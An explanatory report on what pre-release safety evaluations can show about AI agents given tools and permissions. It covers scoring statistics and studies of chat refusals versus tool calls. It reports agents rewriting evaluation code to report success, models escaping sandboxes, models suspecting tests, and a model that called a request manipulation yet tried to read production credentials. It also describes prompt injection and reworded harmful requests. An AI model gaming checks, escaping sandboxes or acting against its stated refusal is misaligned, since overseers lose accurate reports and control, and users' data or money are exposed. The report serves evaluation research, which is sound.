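# What pre-release safety evaluations can and cannot show about AI systems deployed with new integrations and permissions

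## What do safety evaluations test, and what do customers deploy?

A pre-release safety evaluation is a test for unsafe behaviour that a developer, the organisation that trains an AI model, runs before release under conditions it chooses. This report covers large language models, which take in and produce text and, with additional software, can send emails, query databases and move money. After release, other organisations, called deployers, use the model with their own data, tools and users. The resulting systems often differ from anything the developer tested.

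A hypothetical company that sells household goods online wants an assistant to answer its customers, and picks a model that passed its developer's safety tests. The company can deploy the assistant as a chat window with no connections, or connect it to up to twelve other systems, including the support mailbox, customer database, order system and payment service. Each connection can be set to off, read-only or read-write. With read-only access to the payment service, the assistant can check whether a customer paid, and with read-write access it can also issue refunds. These plans are ordinary enough that OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling* lists account lookup and refunds for lost orders among its first examples of what to connect to a model.

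### How a test produces a number

The developer assembles a set of prompts or tasks, runs the model on each, and has a scorer mark the results as safe or unsafe. The scorer may be a person, a fixed rule (such as checking whether a protected file was deleted), or another language model with marking instructions. The score is the share of unsafe results. A benchmark is a set of tasks, with its scorer, that many people reuse.

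In the simplest safety tests, the tester sends requests that the model should refuse, in a single message or over a longer conversation, and counts how often it helps. Counting refusals of harmless requests is useful too, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic ran both kinds of test on its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it in September 2026. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

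Other tests cover agents, which are models that act over several steps by calling tools as well as writing text. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow them. For example, the support assistant might open a complaint containing a line that tells it to forward the last fifty customer messages to another address. Testers plant many such lines and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the harmful result. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had obtained the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. An attack success rate depends on the attacks tested as well as on the model, so a low rate mainly shows that the model resists those particular attacks.

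Other tests check whether an agent takes unsafe actions in a simulated workplace. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) contains 356 such tasks. The agent had a real command line, file system and web browser inside a sandbox (an isolated computer where it could do no outside harm), along with local copies of file-sharing and project-tracking websites and simulated colleagues, some of them with bad intentions. For each run, a script checked the final state of the sandbox for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A language model also read the agent's steps and marked unsafe actions, including attempts that failed.

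The two scorers ranked the models almost in reverse. The language model scored Claude Sonnet 4 as the safest of seven models, with unsafe behaviour in 49% of tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini as the worst, with 73%. The script gave o3-mini the lowest rate, 32%, while Sonnet 4 stayed at 49%. One reading is that the weaker models attempted more harm but completed less of it. Both scorers' percentages exclude runs in which the agent got stuck before it reached the dangerous part of the task, which made up 35 to 49% of runs depending on the model. Counting those runs, Sonnet 4's rate falls to about 30% of all tasks. These models are old and their rates are out of date, but with any score calculated this way, a more capable agent that gets stuck less often will also reach the dangerous part of the task more often.

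According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its newest model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that someone is testing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

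Each of these scores uses a different unit. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found that each introduced its own main measure, such as a harm score, an unsafe rate or an attack success rate, and that only two gave more weight to worse harms. The second finding may matter more to a deployer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and a plain failure rate would count those errors the same as a badly worded apology.

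### What the deployer runs

Customers deploy a configuration, which consists of the model version, system prompt, scaffold, integrations, permission set and safeguards. Different people control different parts of it.

| Part | What it is | In the support assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | One particular release of the trained model | The release the company picked | The developer makes it; the deployer chooses among those on offer |
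| System prompt | The standing instructions a deployer gives the model ahead of any user's message | "Be brief. Pass legal threats to a manager." | The deployer; in the developer's own apps, the developer |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory | The support software | The deployer, or a vendor that sells it the software |
| Integrations | Connections between the agent and other systems | Mailbox, customer database, payment service and nine others | The deployer chooses them; outside suppliers may write the connecting software |
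| Permission set | The list of what the agent may read, change, send or spend through its integrations | Read all orders; refund up to £50 | The deployer |
| Safeguards | Filters and checks that block or hold a request, an answer or an action | A filter on hacking requests; a manager's approval for large refunds | The developer for those in its service; the deployer for its own |

Changing one part of a deployed system, such as the system prompt, can change its behaviour even if the model stays the same. In July 2026 Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 on claude.ai, its chat site, with the same model on the API, the programming interface that deployers build on, without a system prompt. The safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations, and Anthropic saw a similar improvement with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic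 also reported that it had largely dealt with issues in Mythos 5, some of them in child safety, by updating the claude.ai system prompt while it worked on the training of later models. A system prompt that a deployer writes from scratch may lack those safety instructions.

Safeguards can complicate even the top row of the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold under two names, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and restricted access to Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable customers therefore get some answers from a model they did not choose.

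### How an integration works

A language model produces only text. To let it act, programmers give it a way to write requests, known as tool calls, that other software carries out.

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle never arrived. The scaffold sends the model her message, the system prompt and a list of available tools. Each tool performs one operation, and the list gives its name, a plain-language description and the details a call must contain, such as an order number and an amount for a refund. All of this enters the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. The model might first output a call to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup and sends back the result, usually as text, along with everything that came before. The model may then call the refund tool, and the process repeats until the model writes a reply to the customer instead of another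 call.

The model never calls the payment service itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, which other code, usually the deployer's, then runs. The model receives the tool's specification and the result, but never the code in between, so the deployer has considerable control over what the tool can do. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in details that the application already has. For example, if the customer has chosen an order from a menu, the refund tool need not accept an order number, because the code can supply it. Two companies can therefore both have "a refund tool" when one lets the model refund any order in the system and the other only the order on the customer's screen. A test of the more restricted tool would reveal little about the other.

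An integration also changes the model's input before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the API builds a single system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the deployer's own instructions, and it recommends describing every tool in at least three or four sentences. If the company switches on the calendar and loads its tools from the start, the model therefore has a different system prompt when it answers the woman with the missing kettle, whose problem has nothing to do with calendars. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn to improve accuracy, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Twelve integrations can easily exceed that number, since a mailbox alone might add separate tools to search, read, draft and send.

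The results are also text, and outsiders may have written some of it. For example, an order record can include a delivery note that the customer typed. Attackers can use such text for prompt injection, even on the read-only setting.

The tools a model uses in deployment may also differ from those it was trained on. For a few common operations, such as running shell commands or editing files, Anthropic publishes standard tool specifications and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with them. Anthropic says that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. It also says that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that deployers define themselves. Most tool use therefore involves tools that Claude has had less training on, though the reported difference in reliability is about competence, not safety.

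Many integrations now share a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, dates it to 2024, when Anthropic introduced it to connect AI applications with external systems. Under the protocol, a program called a server offers tools, and the agent's software asks it for the list and sends it the calls. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), announced a new version in July with endorsements from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and put downloads of its main programming kits at close to half a billion a month. (Downloads include automatic ones, so they are a loose guide to how many agents are at work.)

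The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to connect agents to tools but leaves most of the safety decisions to whoever connects them, so an agent that follows the protocol correctly can still have a dangerous set of permissions. The draft specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it does not prescribe how to involve one. It allows the list of tools to vary with the caller's permissions and to change over time. It also warns agent software to distrust a server's notes on how its tools behave unless the server is trustworthy.

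### Two ways for a score to mislead

A score has internal validity if it is right for the set-up the tester ran. It can have this without external validity, which requires the score to hold in another set-up too.

Failures within an evaluation are often mundane. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated airline customers, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated one measure of performance by nearly 50%. They also cite agents that inflated their results by rewriting the evaluation code to report success. In safety tests, problems often begin with how "unsafe" is defined. The two scorers in *OpenAgentSafety* differed partly because one counted attempts and the other counted damage, so readers need to know which scorer produced a rate to interpret it.

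A careful test is not enough for external validity. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), there must also be a connection between the setting of the evaluation and the setting of use, which is hard to establish in open-ended conversation because what people type next depends on the model's answers, the interface and the workflow around it. A payment integration changes what users write as well as what the agent can do, since a customer who learns that the assistant can issue refunds will write different messages from one who knows that it can only apologise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds two requirements: enough test cases to tell a real difference from chance, and grounds for thinking that the model's good behaviour extends beyond the items in the test.

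Whether a limitation of a test affects its internal or external validity depends on what evaluators claim to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a test that cuts an agent off after a fixed amount of text. If evaluators claim to measure the agent's general ability at cyberattacks, the cut-off undermines the measurement itself, which is a problem of internal validity. If they claim only to measure this model with this scaffold and budget, the measurement is valid but may not carry over to other settings, which is a question of external validity. Similarly, the same safety test may be used to support the rather broad claim that "this model resists prompt injection" or the much narrower claim that "this model, in our scaffold, with our simulated mailbox, resisted these attacks". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with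 experiments on people who use AI, recommends the narrower kind of claim, treating a single study as evidence about a specific configuration.

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who reported that raters disagree about what is unsafe and that it is unclear how to address persistent threats to external validity. Five interviews is a small sample, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a much broader review, also describes a gap between pre-deployment evaluations and the real world. It mentions error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones.

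Suppose the developer of the support assistant's model did everything right. The model refused harmful requests in chat, ignored the instructions planted in a simulated mailbox and kept within its limits in the simulated tasks, and every score was correct for its set-up. The company now switches on the real mailbox, the customer database and the payment service, so the assistant can read mail, look up customers and issue refunds. This is one of the several hundred thousand combinations that the twelve switches allow. No amount of testing can show exactly how often this configuration will fail, or how badly. How much do the developer's scores reduce that uncertainty?

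## What can a score prove about a configuration nobody tested?

A perfect score does not rule out failures, even in the configuration the developer tested. Suppose the developer tested the support assistant's model in 1,000 simulated customer conversations, using its own scaffold and a simulated mailbox, and saw no unsafe results. The model may never fail in that set-up, or it may fail so rarely that no failure occurred in 1,000 runs.

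### How much a clean record rules out

Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails, and assume that the runs are independent, so that one run's result does not make another's more or less likely. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n runs are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

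(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If the true rate is 0.3%, a company that handles 50,000 conversations a month can expect 150 failures a month from a model with a perfect score.

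Doctors have used this arithmetic for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who read about an operation with no reported complications, or who have not yet had a serious complication themselves.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 runs gets this clean record |
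|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

A clean record is good evidence against common failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that failed on 1% of such prompts would pass all of them only about once in 200 attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reports that when the question is whether a model's failure rate is 1% or half that, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. For rates below about 0.13%, the single failure carries more evidence, and the clean record soon provides almost none. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

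Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each. A deployer that picks the model with the slightly better safety score may therefore be relying on a difference due to chance.

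The upper limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. Suppose a deployer tests each of twelve integrations 100 times, sees no failures, and gets an upper limit of about 3% for each. The deployer then adds the limits and concludes that a task using all twelve could fail about 35% of the time. If all twelve failure rates really were at their limits, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests would be 0.05^12, or about one in four quadrillion. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. It is safest to use each limit separately, as the highest failure rate that its test did not rule out.

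### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

The 1,000 runs may also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would. Testers often write perhaps 100 scenarios and run each ten times, because a model's output varies from run to run. But a scenario that goes well once will probably go well again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent. The same problem arises when different questions share material. When Miller accounted for this grouping in Anthropic models' results on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the standard error (the usual measure of a score's imprecision) tripled.

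Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs count as about 182 independent trials. Using 182 instead of 1,000 in the zero-failure formula raises the upper limit from 0.3% to 1.6%.

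*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that this last step is a rough shortcut. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate and describes how those rates vary. For the same figures, it gives a limit of about 1.0%. Both methods give a limit several times higher than the naive one. If no run failed, the tester also can't estimate the correlation ρ from the results, because they are all the same. The tester has to either take ρ from earlier tests in which some runs failed or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, and count only the 100 scenarios, which gives a limit of 3%.

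The choice of unit can matter this much in real reports. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method raised no false signal on any of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Splitting the same components by operating condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and uses the 54 cases only as description. It also says the claim gives no guarantee for types of component outside the sample.

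For attacks, the right unit may be larger still. If an expert sends an agent a hundred planted instructions, adjusting each based on the last, that is one trial of whether this expert can break the agent. A second trial needs a fresh start, with a different expert or at least no knowledge carried over from the first. Developers seldom publish enough for a reader to make these corrections. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by a single author at a security company's lab, gives a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers. It found only one binary harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact total. None of the documents reported how strongly the results were correlated.

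### Small rates over long tasks

A low failure rate per action can add up to a substantial risk over a long task. If an agent takes an unsafe action 0.1% of the time and a task needs 200 actions, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. An agent that works through a week's refund requests in one session could easily take 200 actions.

The 18% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful here because every action in a task shares the same instructions and history, and often the same misunderstanding. If one task in 1,000 goes wrong at every step and the others never do, the failure rate is 0.1% both per action and per task. If no task contains more than one failure, the same per-action rate gives a per-task rate of 20%. The per-task rate could be anywhere between these extremes, so a deployer who needs to know it needs a test that scores whole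 tasks.

Dependence between steps can also make a system look safer than it is. Some harms require several steps to succeed in order, such as finding a password, logging in and copying out a database. Multiplying the steps' separate success rates can underestimate the chance that they all succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one hidden condition decides whether every step succeeds. If that condition holds in 1% of attempts at the whole task, each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time when tested alone, and both succeed together 1% of the time. Multiplying their separate rates would give 0.01%.

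Their main result concerns whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed step. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often divide a long task into milestones, start the agent at each one from a prepared state, and record whether it passes. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts. Whether an agent can keep partial progress depends a good deal on its scaffold and integrations, since a memory file or shared drive may preserve progress that would be lost in a new chat.

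Both figures assume that an agent in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and point out that the evaluation does not test it.

### What reweighting can fix

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions. The clustering corrections help in estimating the broader accuracy if the benchmark's questions are a fair sample of that universe. A deployment with a live payment service may fall outside it, so statistics alone may not show how the model will perform there.

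Divide a deployment into contexts, meaning the kinds of situation that the agent meets, such as an order query, a refund dispute or an email with planted instructions. If w_c is the share of use that falls in context c, and r_c is the failure rate there, the failure rate in use is

R = Σ w_c r_c, summed over all contexts.

A test score is an average of the failure rates in different contexts, weighted by each context's share of the tests. The developer sets those shares by deciding how many tests of each kind to write. Suppose 90% of the test conversations were order queries, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10% were refund disputes, with a failure rate of 2%. The score is 0.29%. If a company's real traffic is 60% order queries and 40% refund disputes, the failure rate in use is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2%, or 0.86%, about three times the score. The company can calculate this without running new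 tests, as long as the developer publishes results by context and the failure rate within each context is the same in the company's deployment.

This correction, called reweighting, in effect multiplies each test result by its context's share in use divided by that context's share in the test, so refund disputes count four times as much as before (40% divided by 10%). If the developer ran only a few tests in some context, those results will carry great weight and the corrected figure will be unreliable. If the developer ran none, the ratio is undefined and there are no results to multiply.

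In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to use logs of an agent's past behaviour to predict the effect of adding a retry gate, a safeguard that refuses a risky command and lets the agent try something else. Their log held 7,200 runs in a sandbox without such a gate, so it contained no examples of what the agent does after a refusal. They could not tell from the log alone whether either of two proposed gates was acceptable. They then restored the sandbox to the moment of each refusal and ran the agent onward from there. This settled both questions with half the agent calls of a live test, though they calculated the size of that test only afterwards.

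### The worst case for untested use

Without data or further assumptions, the failure rate in untested contexts could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If 10% of use falls in untested contexts and the system fails 0.1% of the time in tested ones, the tested contexts contribute 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.09%, to the overall failure rate. The untested contexts contribute between 0 and 10%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.09% to 10.09%.

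The width of that range equals the untested share of use. Another million tests of the contexts already covered would make the 0.09% more precise but leave the width at 10 percentage points. Testing half of the remaining contexts, by share of use, would halve the width. If the 0.1% is only an upper limit from tests that found no failures, the bottom of the range drops to zero.

An assistant is unlikely to fail every time it meets something new, and the range narrows quickly if the deployer assumes less than the worst. Suppose that untested contexts fail at most ten times as often as tested ones, or 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.19%. If the factor is a hundred, the overall rate is at most 1.09%. These bounds are much more useful, but they depend almost entirely on the assumed factor, for which the test supplied no evidence.

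Even the tested 90% needs an assumption, which Zhao and colleagues call invariance, that everything the change leaves in place behaves as before. Adding an integration can easily break this assumption, because the new tool's description changes the model's input in every conversation, so strictly speaking no context is exactly the one the developer tested. Zhao and colleagues also require that the agent not act differently because it knows about the change. In their sandbox, predictions failed when the prompt mentioned the gate. They also failed when test runs started from a clean workspace but the live agents shared a workspace.

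### A bound from machine-learning theory

Researchers studied a similar question long before anyone deployed language-model agents. A company might train a spam filter on one group's email and give it to a new user, whose email is different. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often such a classifier can be wrong in the new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

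ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ.

The error rate of the classifier h in the new setting (the target, T) is at most the sum of its error rate in the old setting (the source, S), half the distance between the inputs in the two settings, and λ, the combined error in both settings of the best single classifier available. If even the best classifier does badly in either setting, λ is large, and a low error rate in the old setting guarantees little about the error rate in the new one.

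An analyst can estimate the distance from unscored inputs alone by mixing examples from both settings and training a second classifier to tell them apart. The more easily the classifier succeeds, the greater the distance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reports a related comparison, using a different measure of similarity, in which prompts from two safety benchmarks had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and less than 0.06 to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the gap doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

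λ is harder, because measuring it takes scored results from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of those would hardly need the old data. They set λ aside in their own experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, on the reasonable ground that words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

A change in an agent's permissions can increase λ without changing the model's inputs. For example, two configurations might have refund tools that look identical to the model. In the developer's test, the code behind the tool holds every refund for a manager to approve, while in the company's deployment it pays immediately. For a doubtful claim, the right choice may be to submit the refund in the first configuration but not in the second. The model sees the same text in both, so the distance between the inputs is zero.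 If the right choice differs in 5% of contexts, however, no fixed rule for responding to that text can have a combined error below 5%, so λ is at least 5%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the general point that a meaningful bound has to reflect differences in the right answers as well as in the inputs.

The theorem covers classifiers that choose between two labels, so it shouldn't be used to calculate a limit on an agent's errors. Even for the Amazon reviews, with books or DVDs as the old setting and clothing as the new one, the formula guaranteed nothing better than a coin toss, because the estimated distance alone was well above one half. The real errors did rise with the distance, however. For a deployer, the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what has to be small before an old score is good evidence about a new setting.

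### Half a million configurations

With three settings for each of its twelve integrations, the support assistant has 3^12, or 531,441, possible configurations, before anyone edits the system prompt or changes the refund limit. Bringing the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1% would take 3,000 failure-free runs of each configuration, or about 1.6 billion in all. Any deployer will have to test a few combinations and reason about the others.

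But these half a million configurations share a model and most of a system prompt, so they will share many causes of failure. An assistant that ignores instructions planted in the support mailbox will probably ignore them in the sales mailbox too. Engineers and doctors often reason this way, and there is a respectable statistical case for it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that when an event has not yet occurred in the data, analysts should use all the outside information they have, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Results from similar configurations are outside information of this kind, and an evaluator who ignored them would be treating an assistant with a new calendar connection as an entirely new model.

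The reply is right, but it assumes that the new configuration belongs to the family the developer tested, with no particular reason to expect it to be worse. Statisticians call this exchangeability. A deployer could justify this assumption by drawing configurations at random. If 20 random picks out of the 531,441 all proved sound, the zero-failure bound would limit the unsound ones to 13.9% of the total, which is still about 74,000 configurations. But companies choose integrations because they let the assistant do more, and that also increases the damage it can do.

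How plausible the assumption is therefore depends on the change. Read-only access to a calendar adds little more than some text to the model's context, so a deployer might reasonably expect the old failure rates to hold roughly. But if the payment service moves from read-only to read-write, earlier tests, however many, can't show how often the system will issue wrongful refunds, because no configuration without write permission could issue a refund. Other changes, such as a new scaffold or the step from a chat window to an agent with tools, fall between these cases. Their effects are hard to guess, so the assumption has to be tested experimentally.

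## Does a model that refuses in chat also hold back when it has tools?

Suppose someone asks the support assistant for another customer's home address. In a chat window with no tools, the model can only write text, so if it refuses, nothing else happens. With read access to the customer database, it can write text and make a tool call in the same response, and the two can conflict. If the model writes that it can't share the address but also calls the lookup tool, the scaffold will run the lookup.

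The first evidence of this problem dates from 2024. According to *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a team at Scale AI found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks from the same year, measured how often agents refused and how much of the harmful tasks they completed, and noted that some refusals came only after several tool calls. But it reported the two totals separately, so if a model refused in half its runs and did harm in half, readers can't tell whether those were the same runs.

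### Refusals and tool calls in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira set out to count that overlap. They gave six models tools in simulated workplaces from six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The tools returned invented records that included fake personal details. Most of the requests were harmful, and many used a known trick for getting round refusals, such as a false claim of authority.

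Every request ran under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety prompt also told it to check that a request was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of making the call. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to call tools first and freely. With two wordings of each request, three levels of monitoring and three repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 controls that used legitimate requests.

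Fixed rules checked each tool call. A run passed on actions if the model attempted no forbidden call, and on text if the final message contained a refusal and none of the planted details. A "gap" is a run that passed on text but failed on actions.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging prompt | No tool call at all, neutral prompt | No forbidden call among runs with a tool call, neutral prompt |
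|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 22% | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 14% | 11% |

The choice of system prompt changed Claude's rate by 21 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 57. These figures are less precise than they look because the roughly 756 runs behind each of the first three columns come from only 84 prompts. But most of the differences between system prompts remained when Cartagena and Teixeira kept just one run of each set-up.

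Even under the safety prompt, all six models had gaps, 219 in total, or about 5% of the runs with harmful requests. The share of refusals accompanied by an attempted forbidden call varied widely by model. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, it was 79% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude. Under the safety prompt, it ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

Some of these gaps may be less alarming than they sound, because tool calls come before the final message. A model may open a record, see what it contains and only then decline to pass it on. Declining at that point limits the harm from a lookup, but it doesn't reverse a refund the model has already issued.

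The definition of a forbidden call is also broad. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that read sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever the model asked for. An agent that opened a record to check whether the user had a right to see it would have failed the test.

### Safer models or less active ones?

Most of Claude's lead comes from runs in which it used no tools. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs, and these runs pass automatically because they contain no forbidden call. The six models' pass rates range from 21% to 80% across all runs, but only from 11% to 24% among runs with at least one call. The safety prompt also worked largely by reducing tool use. It raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a tool call from 22% to 67%, but the pass rate among its runs with a call rose only from 11% to 15%.

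Tool use also explains DeepSeek's odd result. When the model was encouraged to use tools, it for some unknown reason used them less, averaging 1.8 calls per run instead of 3.4. As a result, its pass rate rose from 21% to 50%.

Cartagena and Teixeira take the narrow range among runs with a tool call as a sign that all six models reason about safety equally poorly once they start using tools. This may be unfair to Claude. Making no call is usually the right response to a harmful request, so excluding those runs discards most of a careful model's successes. A tester also needs to know how often the model uses its tools for legitimate requests to tell care from inactivity. Claude made no forbidden calls in its 648 control runs, but a model that never used a tool would have got the same result.

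The models' written reasoning suggests that they make some forbidden calls because they rely on the tools to block unauthorized access. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt at manipulation and wrote that it should not help to bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials anyway, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. Blocking software stopped the calls in that run, but in the runs without it, the tools returned everything, and Claude couldn't see their code to check whether they had access controls.

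The experiment used that blocking software in a third of the runs, where it stopped forbidden calls and removed personal details from tool results. Under the neutral prompt, the software reduced the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and then repeated planted details to the user. The reduction was 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The software had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

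Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches bad calls but doesn't deter them. Their design could hardly have shown deterrence, because a model found out about the blocking only when the software denied one of its calls, and by then the run had already failed. A denial might well discourage further attempts, but those didn't affect the score. An independent replication would be useful because Cartagena also publishes the enforcement library, and its rules both blocked calls and scored them.

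### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* gave the models tools in every run, so it can't show what they would have done in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings with 2,304 prompts on finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. They wrote each request in three versions, one for plain chat and two for a model with tools. The second of the tool versions also pressured the model to comply.

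Their 20 rules judge a call based on its contents, so they are narrower than a ban on all data access. A call counts as unsafe if, for example, it requests protected health data or leaves a required approval blank. Among runs with tools where the request was harmless, the rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4%.

The main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of the harmful requests a model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when the model had tools.

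| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls with tools, requests refused in chat | The same, with pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail once the models had tools. Chat scores alone would not have shown this difference. Pressure increased the divergence between chat and tool use in Qwen and Mistral but not in the other three models. A system prompt instruction to act safely reduced the divergence in every model, from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

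Command R's low figure is again largely due to inactivity. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so the same inactivity would often keep it from doing the job it was deployed for.

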